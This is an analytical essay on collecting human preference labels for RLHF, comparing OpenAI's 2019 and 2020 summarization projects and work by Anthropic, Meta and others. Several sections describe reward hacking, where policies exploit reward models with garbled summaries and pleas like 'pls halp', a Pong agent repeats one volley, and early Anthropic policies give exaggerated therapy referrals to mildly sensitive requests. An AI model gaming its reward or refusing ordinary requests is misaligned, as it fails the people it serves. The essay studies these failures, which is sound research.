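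The check detected large changes more easily than small ones. One stage of the project included 438 comparisons between human summaries and those from the supervised model then in use. In a sample of that size, chance alone moves the preference rate by about 2.4 points, so a real change of 2 or 3 points would have been hard to see. The team also replaced the supervised model several times, which reset the baseline each time.

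A larger weakness is that the check could miss some changes in raters' preferences. If raters gradually came to like a trait found only in the reinforcement-learned policies' summaries, their choices between supervised and human summaries might not change. The researchers' own relabeling could catch this drift if they relabeled enough recent summaries and had not developed the same taste.

### Which models wrote the summaries

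The team trained four generations of reward models, whereas a single 2019 run had fitted its reward model 20 times. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, said in an online discussion of OpenAI's announcement that the batches seemed mainly a practical simplification, because researchers could examine each large set of labels as a whole.

Stiennon and colleagues list the sources of both summaries for every group of comparisons. Some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Others came from a method called best-of-N, in which the team sampled N summaries from a supervised model, scored them with a reward model and kept the one with the highest score. Adding up the counts gives this picture:

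| Reward model | Comparisons so far | New comparisons | New ones with output from a reinforcement-learned policy | New ones with that or best-of-N output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0 | 4,192 (13%) |
| third | 47,145 | 5,231 | 2,599 (50%) | 4,793 (92%) |
| fourth (final) | 64,709 | 17,564 | 12,081 (69%) | 15,074 (86%) |

The final sum is 123 short of OpenAI's stated total of 64,832 comparisons, and the team does not explain the difference. The released training data contain even more comparisons, partly because they include 5,614 between two summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, a pairing missing from OpenAI's list. These discrepancies barely affect the share of comparisons that include output from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which is about 21% in the released data, by Hugging Face's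 counts, and 23% in OpenAI's list.

That overall share changed greatly during the project. The first 41,914 comparisons, 65% of the final total, include no output from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. About half of them compared a human-written summary with a model's, and most of the rest compared two summaries from the same supervised model. Up to that point, the project was close to training on a fixed dataset, apart from the best-of-N summaries.

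Even the third group was less up to date than its 50% suggests. Its only reinforcement-learned policy had trained against the first reward model, although the second already existed. That policy had also barely moved from the supervised model, with a KL divergence of 1.8. Best-of-N moves even less for small N. Its divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.2 when the team keeps the best of 8 summaries and only 5.2 when it keeps the best of 512.

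The last group was very different because it included summaries from three policies trained against the third reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. These policies had reached divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. In 8,293 of the 17,564 comparisons, both summaries came from the same policy, either the one at 9.4 or the one at 19.0. These labels were the final reward model's most useful training data for ranking the output of a heavily trained policy. People also disagreed most on this kind of comparison, whereas the main agreement figure of 77% comes from pairs of supervised summaries.

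Stiennon and colleagues did not plan this progression. They write that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from," that they chose what seemed best at the time, and that a simpler, more systematic approach would probably work as well. The groups also differ in size and in the models that wrote the summaries, and the raters had more experience by the end, so the table can't show how much any one kind of comparison helped.

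The reward models that trained the two final policies were not themselves trained on those policies' summaries, because the project ended before another batch could include them. This probably mattered little for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Its divergence was 18.0, and the final reward models had already trained on 4,677 comparisons with summaries from a policy of the same size at 19.0. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 14.0, but all the reinforcement-learned summaries in the training data came from 1.3-billion-parameter policies. Its reward model therefore had to score summaries from a larger reinforcement-learned policy than any in its training data.

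## Did batches and close contact cause the 2020 gains?

OpenAI's 2020 project produced summaries that its raters and its researchers both liked, which the 2019 project had failed to do. Better labels are a plausible reason. But OpenAI also changed the models, the data and the training method, and it never tested batches or close contact separately from these changes.

### How good the 2020 summaries were

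In their main evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries written by the posters. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, won 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70% of the time, according to OpenAI's blog post.

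Some of that success came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit. To remove this effect, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which models had written the summaries and how their lengths compared, then used it to calculate what the raters would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. The larger model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size.

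Raters also scored single summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger feedback model a perfect score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. Coverage of the post's important content improved most. The model also did well on news articles, although none of its feedback training involved news. It averaged 5.25 there, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model and 5.40 for a model that was trained on news summaries and wrote much longer ones.

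These results show that training on preferences beat imitation in 2020. They do not explain the improvement since 2019, because raters that year also preferred the feedback model to a supervised one, by 97% to 3% on Reddit. The 2019 raters also preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4%, so on that measure the disappointing 2019 model did better than either 2020 model.

Win rates from the two years are not comparable, because the raters, their instructions and the human summaries all changed. OpenAI published no direct comparison between the two years' models. Length may have inflated the 2019 figure, since raters saw only model summaries of 55 to 75 tokens, while Reddit users often write much shorter ones. The 2020 team kept only human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because it had found that those under 16 were usually poor.

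### What OpenAI gave credit for

Stiennon and colleagues present batches and hands-on contact as two changes "to improve human data quality". They write that their procedure resulted in high agreement between raters and researchers on labels, but they do not say that the two changes alone produced better summaries. They also list much larger models and changes to the training algorithm as differences from the 2019 project.

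OpenAI's blog post divides the credit slightly differently, among a larger reward model and policy, more feedback data, close monitoring of agreement and frequent feedback to raters. It describes the contact with raters in some detail but does not mention batches.

Anyone who credits the better summaries to the new way of collecting labels therefore needs a longer argument, and OpenAI measured only parts of it:

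| Step in the argument | Evidence | Did OpenAI measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 raters often disagreed with the researchers | agreement on 100 comparisons | yes |
| Fast, continuous collection was one cause | poor raters came to light too late | no, it had no slower group for comparison |
| Batches allowed better checks | OpenAI's account of its procedure | no, but it is hard to doubt |
| Checks and contact raised agreement | higher agreement in 2020 | only before and after, with different raters and summaries |
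| Better labels improved the reward model | leaving out raters with low agreement did not help | only within the 2020 group |
| A better reward model improved the summaries | comparison with ROUGE, the word-overlap score | partly |

For the last step, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N: they drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and picked the best by either ROUGE or a reward model's score. As they drew more summaries, selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by the reward model, and its best results were much worse, so what a model learns to maximize clearly matters. But even a good reward model has limits. When the team trained policies with very weak KL penalties, raters liked the summaries less and less while the reward model's scores kept rising.

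The step from better labels to a better reward model has the weakest support. Leaving out low-agreement raters brought no gain, which suggests that a few points of agreement make little difference to the reward model among raters who understand the task. The earlier screening could still have had a large benefit, because it had already removed the worst raters.

### Did the labels really improve?

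Another way to compare the two years is to express raters' agreement with researchers, above chance, as a share of the researchers' own agreement above chance:

$$s = \frac{a_{\text{rater–researcher}} - c}{a_{\text{researcher–researcher}} - c}$$

As before, $a$ is measured agreement and $c$ is chance agreement. If $s = 1$, a rater predicts a researcher's choice as well as another researcher would. The figures in the 2019 paper's main text give $s = (46-25)/(60-25) = 0.60$. The lower figure in its appendix table gives $s = (38-25)/(61-25) = 0.36$. The main 2020 figures give $s = (77-50)/(73-50) = 1.17$.

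If each comparison has one right answer, people find it independently, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other options, this share measures the rater's skill relative to a researcher's, whether there were two options or four. Agreement above chance then depends on the product of two people's skill, so dividing the rater-researcher rate by the researcher-researcher rate cancels out one researcher's skill.

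The 2020 share has a standard error of about 0.2, and a value above 1 is probably luck. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other only 69% of the time on the same kind of summary, which would imply a share of about 0.9. The summaries also came from different models in the two years. Still, a rise from 0.60 or less to around 1 is too large for chance alone to explain.

A second sign of improvement does not depend on how good either year's model was. In both projects, OpenAI tested a summary that copies the first three sentences of the post. On Reddit, the 2019 raters preferred it to the human-written summary by 97% to 3%. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts in their human evaluations. Their reward models, trained on the new raters' choices, scored the human-written summary higher than the first three sentences 63%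 of the time for the smaller model and 56% for the larger.

Part of this reversal may come from better human summaries, since the 2020 team removed those that were too short or too long. Its reward model scored the removed summaries a little more than 0.5 points lower on average. A gain of 0.5 points multiplies a summary's odds of winning by about 1.6, which would raise a 3% win rate to only about 5%, so filtering by length explains little of the change. This comparison is rough because it uses people's majority votes for one year and a reward model's scores for the other. But the result fits OpenAI's account that the 2020 labels no longer rewarded copying for its own sake.

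### What else changed between the projects

Better labels could have been real without being the main reason for better summaries. Several other changes could also have improved them:

| | 2019 Reddit model | 2020 Reddit models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point in the main runs | GPT-2 | a model trained on human summaries |
| Length of model summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | 48 tokens or fewer |
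| Choice given to raters | best of four | better of two |
| Value function | shares a network with the policy | has its own network |
| Randomness when writing summaries for the final evaluation | moderate (temperature 0.7) | none (temperature 0) |

The model that training starts from matters most for copying, the fault that made the 2019 results look so poor. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, starting from a supervised model cut the share of copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%, with raters from the same company following the same instructions. All the 2020 policies started from supervised models, so this change alone might have removed most of the word-for-word copying, even without better labels.

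Stiennon and colleagues measured copying differently, as the share of a summary's pairs of neighbouring words that also appeared in the post in the same order. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, this overlap fell from 67% with no training on summaries to 49% after supervised training, then rose to 53% after feedback training. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, it fell from 61% to 49% and then to 46%. Most of the drop came from supervised training, in which the models learned to imitate human summaries.

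The labels may still have helped to keep copying low. In 2019, feedback training made every model copy more, including the one that started from human summaries. In 2020, it raised the overlap slightly for the smaller model and lowered it slightly for the larger. If the 2020 labels had favoured copying as much as the 2019 labels did, both models would probably have copied more. Low copying did not guarantee a good summary, though, because the 2019 model that rarely copied was often inaccurate.

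The value function is the part of the training algorithm that estimates an unfinished summary's final score. In 2019 it shared a network with the policy. The 2020 team gave it a separate network so that early corrections to its estimates could not damage the policy's language ability. In a direct test, the separate network led to clearly higher rewards, but the team measured only the reward and did not ask raters to compare the resulting summaries.

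The posts also became easier to work with. The team removed almost 20,000 duplicates and kept only forums that a general reader could understand. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. A summary of a quarrel between partners may be easier for raters to judge, and for models to write, than a summary of a post about an obscure video game.

Batches may also have helped by leaving time to search for a better reward model, which would have been useful even with perfect labels. For each reward model, the 2020 team tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random starting points, then kept the version that best predicted labels held back from training. The team found that the random starting point and the order of the data both affected the result. The 2019 system needed each new reward model in the middle of a policy training run, which left little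 time for this kind of search.

### How much could larger models explain?

Stiennon and colleagues give enough information for a rough estimate. They trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the model's size raised its accuracy in predicting raters' choices by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1. The differences between the two projects then come to:

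| Change from 2019 to 2020 | Doublings | Expected gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 774 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.75 | 1.3 points |
| 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters | 3.1 | 5.6 points |
| 60,000 to 64,832 comparisons | 0.11 | 0.1 points |

More data can therefore explain almost none of the 2020 gains, even though OpenAI's blog post mentions it. The 2019 project may even have had more information for Reddit, since each choice of the best of four summaries gives three comparisons.

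Model size matters more, and it also helped the reward model match the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger reward model on the same labels. When choosing between pairs of supervised summaries, the smaller model agreed with researchers 72% of the time and the larger one 78%, about as often as a human rater did. The standard error on each figure is around 4 points.

A larger policy also writes better summaries, so the reward model's accuracy captures only part of the effect of size. Between the two feedback models, the policy and reward model both doubled in size 2.4 times, and the win rate against human summaries rose from 61% to about 70%, or nearly 4 points per doubling. If the same trend held for smaller models, one the size of the 2019 model would have won about 58% of the time with the 2020 methods. This is a guess from two models, but it suggests that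 the larger size increased the margin over the human summaries and was not essential to beating them.

If the 2019 raters' extra mistakes were all random, a reward model could average them out with enough data. The amount of data it needs grows roughly as $1/s^2$, so matching the results from raters with $s = 1$ would take 2.8 times as many labels at $s = 0.60$ and 7.7 times as many at $s = 0.36$. The 60,000 labels of 2019 would then have been about as useful as 8,000 to 22,000 good ones. At 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling of the labels, the worse labels might have lowered accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.2 points, which is in the same range as the gain from larger models.

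Shared mistakes do much more harm than random ones, because a reward model learns them more firmly as labels are added. If many 2019 raters chose copied summaries to save time, a larger reward model would have learned that habit more accurately. The estimate that assumes random mistakes would then understate the effect of better labels, which could have mattered far more than model size. Whether they did depends on how many of the 2019 mistakes were shared, which can't be determined from the published agreement rates.

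### What reviewers and readers made of the claim

Several people questioned the explanation in 2020. OpenAI submitted its paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer took the paper to claim that offline feedback was better than online feedback, and asked, "But is this tested?" Neither the submission nor the published version tested it. The objection is worded a little unfairly, since OpenAI claimed better labels rather than a general advantage for offline collection. But the two claims are easy to confuse when a paper reports a change in collection schedule alongside much better results.

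A second reviewer wrote that a "high-touch relationship with labelers" could not be a good contribution, and asked for the 2019 method to appear in the experiments. That comparison would have shown how much better the new system was overall, but not which of the many differences between the two systems caused the improvement. A third reviewer asked for more analysis of how the quality and variety of the training pairs affected the reward model, which would have come closer to showing what caused the gains.

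Both sceptical reviewers later raised their scores, the first from 6 to 7 and the second from 2 to 6. The first said the authors had dealt with one major concern, without naming it. The second apologized for underestimating the work and pointed to its impressive results. Neither wrote that OpenAI had shown what caused the results. The meta-review of OpenAI's paper, which sums up the case for accepting it, linked the strong results to "large data scale and model size" and did not mention raters.

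Readers on the forum LessWrong were also divided. In a discussion there of OpenAI's announcement, Rohin Shah listed three main differences from the earlier work: the effort put into data quality, the large batches and the supervised starting point. Shah's main lessons were that data quality becomes very important and that there is a limit to how far even very large models can safely optimize a learned reward.

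The blogger nostalgebraist was more doubtful, and separated two ideas that OpenAI had combined: learning a reward model from people's choices, and using reinforcement learning to make a language model maximize that reward. Either could account for good summaries, and nostalgebraist thought OpenAI had made a better case for the reward model. Gwern Branwen's trouble with reinforcement learning on music supported this view.

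In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N. When the two methods reached the same average reward, raters found the summaries about equally good. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the reward model, not from anything particular to reinforcement learning. This makes OpenAI's emphasis on labels more believable, although the reward model was also larger and had a better starting point than before.

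The other worry nostalgebraist raised is that raters naturally favour a model trained on their own labels. The best reply is that researchers checked the raters' work in the final evaluation and agreed with it 73% of the time, the same as their estimated average agreement on the training data. If the models had learned to exploit a quirk of the raters, agreement should have dropped. However, the standard error was 3 points, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed. The check also could not detect a preference that the raters had picked up from the researchers.

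### What later users of the labels found

OpenAI released its comparisons, so others could repeat the training without hiring raters. Hugging Face's team did so in 2024 with Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It trained each size four times with different random seeds and used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage. Larger models again had more accurate reward models and wrote better summaries. The two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released.

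The summaries in OpenAI's data all came from people or from models other than Pythia, but reward models trained only on this data were still good enough to improve Pythia's summaries. So for this task, a policy can improve a good deal without labels on its own outputs. Labels also seem to stay useful when a team moves to a new model, at least when the models and the task are similar.

OpenAI's released training data contain 47 different pairings of summary sources, including policies that OpenAI had trained on earlier batches. Anyone who trains on these data therefore benefits from several rounds of collection, so their results can't show that OpenAI could have collected everything in one go. A fairer test of fresh labels would be to train one reward model on OpenAI's first batches alone and another on the same number of comparisons from the whole project.

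The reproduction is also limited because Hugging Face's team used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to judge the summaries. The win rates therefore do not show whether OpenAI's researchers would have liked Pythia's summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which studies AI feedback as a substitute for human feedback, also used the released set of about 92,000 comparisons. This reuse shows that other researchers found the labels valuable, but not whether batched collection or close contact with raters made them valuable.

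Training new models on the 2019 labels would be more informative. Researchers could train the same modern reward model separately on each year's labels, then test both versions on the same summaries. Any difference between them would reflect the labels and the outputs they covered, rather than model size. Hugging Face's team did not try this, and the loss of part of the 2019 data would make it harder now.

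### Batches or contact?

OpenAI's explanation is plausible because raters agreed with researchers much more often, raters stopped favouring copied openings on Reddit, and the reward model predicted the researchers' choices well. But larger models and a supervised start would have improved the summaries in any case, and no experiment shows how much of the gain they account for.

Separating the effect of batches from the effect of contact is even harder. Contact is the more direct way to improve labels, because a rater who thinks copying is a sign of quality will keep thinking so in a slow batch unless somebody explains what the researchers want. Batches may have mattered mostly because they made useful contact possible and helped the team build better reward models from the labels it had.

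"Contact" also covers several measures that a team could adopt separately. OpenAI paid raters by the hour, dismissed the weakest, wrote longer instructions and made raters read each summary before the post. Any of these could have discouraged raters from favouring copied summaries, even without video calls. Hourly pay is an especially strong candidate, because OpenAI suspected that some 2019 raters had favoured copied summaries so that they could work quickly by just checking for copying.

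A test of label quality alone would have required fairly little labeling. OpenAI could have split new raters into four groups, one for each combination of fast or slow deadlines and access or no access to researchers. Detecting a 5-point difference in agreement with researchers, at rates of around 75%, would have required about 600 comparisons per group, spread over enough raters that no one person's habits determined the result. If every group answered the same comparisons, the researchers would have had to label those 600 only once.

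## Do comparisons of the current model's outputs make training better?

When OpenAI moved to batched collection in 2020, it still showed raters summaries from its newer models. Comparisons of a current model's outputs can correct a reward model where policies have learned to exploit it, and the few tests with human raters suggest that they improve training. None of these tests shows that new labels have to arrive more often than about once a week.

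### How a few comparisons can correct a reward model

Suppose a reward model scores summaries of Reddit posts on two features. It adds 1 point for each key point of the post that the summary covers, and some amount for each plea for help, such as "What should I do?" Ordinary summaries contain one plea at most. Many posts ask for advice, so raters choose a summary with a plea over an otherwise equal one without it 62% of the time. The value of a plea that best fits these choices is

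$$\log\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.5$$

The data contain no summary with four pleas, so the reward model extrapolates and adds 2 points for them. A policy that trains against it will drift from summaries like A towards summaries like B:

| Summary | Key points | Pleas | Score at first | Score after 20 new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

At first, the reward model predicts that a rater would pick B 62% of the time. Real raters find B absurd and would pick it 5% of the time. The KL penalty offers little protection. With $\beta = 0.05$, and if A's probability hasn't changed, the penalty cancels B's half-point lead only once the policy is $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to write B as the starting model was.

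Now raters compare 20 pairs like A and B and choose A in 19 of them. If the reward model has an adjustable term for summaries with more than one plea, its loss is lowest when B scores $\log 19$, or about 2.9 points, below A. B's score drops to 0.6 and A's stays the same. Another 20,000 comparisons of ordinary summaries would only have made the estimated value of a single plea more precise.

A real reward model is a neural network with no separate term for each quirk, so correcting one takes more labels than this and can change other scores. The policy may also learn a new quirk once the old one no longer raises its score, so teams repeat the process.

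### What happens when the reward model stays fixed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pattern, which researchers call over-optimization. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but the outputs improve by people's real preferences only for a while and then often get worse.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against their third reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked human raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As weaker penalties allowed more optimization, raters' preferences fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so raters tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

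One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, more than ten times that of either final policy. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight published examples of such over-optimized summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea such as "pls halp".

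One of the final reward models still had a milder bias toward pleas. The team took human summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 25% of the time. Their training data included no policy with a divergence above 19, so raters may never have had a chance to vote against the quirk in its full form. OpenAI did not publish a matching curve for policies trained against the fourth reward model, which would have shown how much the last batch helped.

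In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's team found signs of the same problem without collecting new ratings. The team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model while scoring them with the second. The two models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores. Both had learned from the same pool of raters and the same kinds of responses, so they probably shared some errors. The gap between either model's scores and people's judgments could therefore have been larger than the gap between the two models.

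The best-known warning against relying on early labels comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The system normally asked for comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing rate. In one experiment, the team gathered all the comparisons at the beginning instead. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. The reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards. The team concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just before it.

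The experiment behind that conclusion about human feedback involved no humans. Software picked the better clip using the game's real score, producing about 5,500 labels in each Atari run. The result is therefore evidence about distribution shift when the labels are perfect.

One commentator on OpenAI's 2020 paper suggested another reason for the strange behaviour, that the 2017 system had no KL penalty to stop the agent from exploiting its reward model. Such a penalty could plausibly help with language models, but it would have been of little use in Pong, where the agent started out playing at random and had to move a long way from its first policy to play well. A language model that already writes decent summaries can improve a lot while staying close to where it began, so early comparisons cover much more of what it will write later. The Pong result therefore probably overstates how much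 a language model needs new comparisons.

### Does adding newer outputs help?

In OpenAI's 2019 test, raters preferred the summarization models trained with fresh comparisons, but the test included very few training runs. Anthropic ran a different test on a chat assistant in 2022.

Anthropic's team collected its comparisons in three stages. Crowdworkers talked with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two responses at each turn. In the first stage, the model had not been through RLHF. In the second, the team used best-of-N, which Anthropic calls rejection sampling, to select responses from such a model's samples, usually with N = 16. In the third, which lasted about five weeks, the crowdworkers talked to RLHF policies. Roughly once a week, the team replaced these with policies trained on the old and new comparisons together.

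The team often had several policies in use at once. RLHF narrows the range of a policy's responses, and the team worried that raters who saw only the newest policy would produce a less varied dataset. It also relied much less than OpenAI on keeping the policy near its starting point. Its KL coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of OpenAI's main setting, so even a KL divergence of 100 lowered a policy's reward by only 0.1 points.

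Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly updates to those trained on the first two stages alone. The newer policies had an unfair advantage, however, because they had about 20% more data and better training settings. So the team trained two more policies under equal conditions, for helpfulness only:

| Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Used in first run | Used in second run | Accuracy of final reward model |
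|---|---|---|---|---|
| model without RLHF | 44,000 | about 44,000 | about 15,000 | 74% |
| best-of-N | 52,000 | none | about 15,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated weekly | 22,000 | none | about 15,000 | 67% |

Each run had its own reward model and policy, with identical settings and nearly equal amounts of data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run. The last column gives the accuracy of a different reward model, trained on all the data, on comparisons held back from training. That model was least accurate on the newest responses, probably because two good responses are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones.

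This is the best controlled evidence from human raters that a mixture including recent outputs beats the same amount of data from the starting model. It is weaker evidence that the outputs of the *latest* policy matter, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling. Picking the best of 16 samples produces a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the model that generated them. If those comparisons produced most of the gain, then showing raters better responses mattered more than showing them responses from the policy in training. The team thought its reward models were unreliable at high scores because they had been trained on too few good responses, which fits either explanation. A third run with only the first two kinds of data would have helped to separate the two.

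Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the team expected that their quality had probably improved. The first run used only comparisons from the original model, whereas two thirds of the second run's data came from models that became available only after the project began. Some of the second run's advantage may therefore have come from better labels. Crowdworkers judged the two final policies against each other, so if their tastes had shifted over the months, the policy trained on more of the recent labels would have matched those tastes better. Each method had only one training run, so chance could have widened or narrowed the gap.

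A simulation separates newness from the other influences more cleanly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so the standard for judging outputs never changed. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. In one version, they trained each round's reward model only on that round's comparisons and restarted the policy from the same supervised model. The fourth reward model had no more labels than the first, but its labels covered outputs from a more heavily trained policy.

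The fourth-round reward model was much harder to exploit than the first-round one. In the first round, the simulated rater's average score became negative for policies that passed a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth, scores stayed positive even at high divergences. Since the number of labels was the same, the improvement must have come from which outputs the labels covered.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round. This gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as a single round provides, so its advantage may come from quantity. Training on a mix of old and new comparisons, no larger than a single round's data, worked slightly better than training on the newest comparisons alone. For most methods, gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. The experiments used small models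 and a consistent rater that never tired, so they are a poor guide to how many rounds would help a company with human raters.

### Problems that new comparisons do not solve

A better reward model does not necessarily fix a policy that has already exploited a worse one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average score from the simulated rater did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. After long training, the policy's outputs varied so little that it could hardly find better ones. Partly resetting the policy by averaging its parameters with its starting parameters worked better on average but still failed in the worst cases.

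Batches also have an advantage unrelated to label quality, which is that researchers can restart the policy between rounds. OpenAI in 2020, Anthropic and Meta all started each new policy from an earlier model, so mistakes learned from one reward model did not carry over directly. Under continuous collection, the same policy keeps training throughout. Frequently refitting the reward model might still correct a flaw before the policy has learned to exploit it much. Wolf and colleagues did not test this, because their policies trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty before any new comparisons arrived.

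Training only on the newest data can make a model worse at some tasks. *Llama 2* describes chat models that went through five RLHF versions. The third version learned only from the best responses of the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta's team then added top responses from all earlier versions, and reports that this fixed the problem. These responses were examples for the policy to imitate, not comparisons for the reward model, but the result, like the simulation, supports keeping old data.

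New comparisons also don't help if researchers ask raters the wrong question. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any slightly sensitive request, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed the least displeasure. For its harmlessness data, the team had asked crowdworkers to provoke the models and pick the *more* harmful response. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. More labels of the same kind would have kept rewarding refusals. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

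Even after five weeks of updates, Anthropic's reward model overrated the policy trained against it. When crowdworkers compared versions of the final policy from different points in training, later versions were better, but by considerably less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy was trained to add one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while in the test it took part from the beginning and its own earlier replies affected what the crowdworker said next. A team that wants comparisons to match the current policy therefore needs recent conversations as well as recent replies.

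Some mismatch between the comparisons and the final policy's outputs always remains, as it did for OpenAI's final policies in 2020, because training on another round of comparisons produces a new policy with different outputs. The only sure way to tell whether the mismatch is small enough to ignore is to have people judge the final policy's outputs.

### How fresh do the comparisons need to be?

Meta's *Llama 2* paper makes the strongest claim for regular updates. It says that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the chat model's outputs change, and that it is important to collect comparisons from the latest models before each new round of training. The paper gives this as a reason for the team's weekly schedule, not as an experimental result.

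The team checked this only indirectly. They also scored their chat models with a second, more general reward model, trained on a variety of public datasets, to see whether its scores diverged from the first's. They saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This is only a guess, because they didn't run a version of the project without the updates. The chat models did improve from version to version, but each version also used more comparisons, and the team changed its training algorithm after the fourth.

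Meta also used new comparisons as an easy check on whether its newest model was better than the previous one. Both models wrote responses for the next batch, and raters chose among those responses. Continuous collection has no natural pause for comparing two finished models and going back to the older one.

Nobody in these projects compared weekly labels from human raters with faster ones. OpenAI's 2019 test and Anthropic's test both suggest that raters should see some outputs from improved models, but neither gives a reason to prefer half an hour to a week.

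Time may be the wrong measure of how outdated labels are, since a policy can change a lot in a day of training or hardly at all over several months. KL divergence from the starting model is more informative. For OpenAI's smaller final policy in 2020, the newest labels were a generation old, but they covered a policy that had moved about as far from the starting model as the final one. KL divergence is still only a rough guide, because two policies can be equally far from the starting model and have quite different quirks.

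Faster collection also causes practical problems, even when the task is easy. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of video clips, but on most Atari games their labels worked no better than simulated ones, and sometimes slightly worse. The team suspected mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace of labeling, which could leave the reward model with many labels from some stages of play and few from others. A batch avoids this uneven coverage because the team decides in advance which outputs raters will see.

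Better evidence is scarce mainly because of cost. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for repeated rounds of training. They noted that open-source groups usually cannot afford to collect new human feedback, and used a preference model trained on public datasets instead. Testing collection schedules directly would be expensive even for a large company, because each schedule leads to different policies, whose outputs need their own labels. At the size of Anthropic's controlled runs, comparing daily, weekly and one-off collection would take up to 132,000 human comparisons, and with a single run of each, any difference could still be due to chance.

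## How many labels can online collection save?

In simulations, online collection has cut the number of comparisons needed about tenfold. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model online on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched offline training on 200,000. By their count, earlier methods for choosing informative comparisons had saved a factor of two to five. A reward model supplied every preference label in their experiment, and nobody has repeated it with human raters.

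A large reward model, or a program that checks answers to maths problems, can label a million pairs for little more than the cost of computing. Researchers who simulate raters this way can therefore afford separate labels for each collection schedule.

### Why a fixed dataset limits learning

Suppose the best policy would write a certain kind of summary 20% of the time, but the starting model writes it only 0.1% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs, about 20 of the 20,000 summaries will be of that kind, and almost certainly no comparison will contain two of them. The reward model can learn from these comparisons that this kind of summary is good, but not which examples of it are best. Once a retrained policy writes such summaries 5% of the time, another 10,000 comparisons will contain about 1,000 of them, and about 25 comparisons will be between two of them.

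The technical term for this is coverage. In the definition that Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use, a dataset covers a policy $\pi$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C$$

where $\mu(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the source of the dataset writes output $y$ for prompt $x$. A small $C$ means that the dataset has plenty of whatever the policy tends to write. In the example, $C$ is at least 200.

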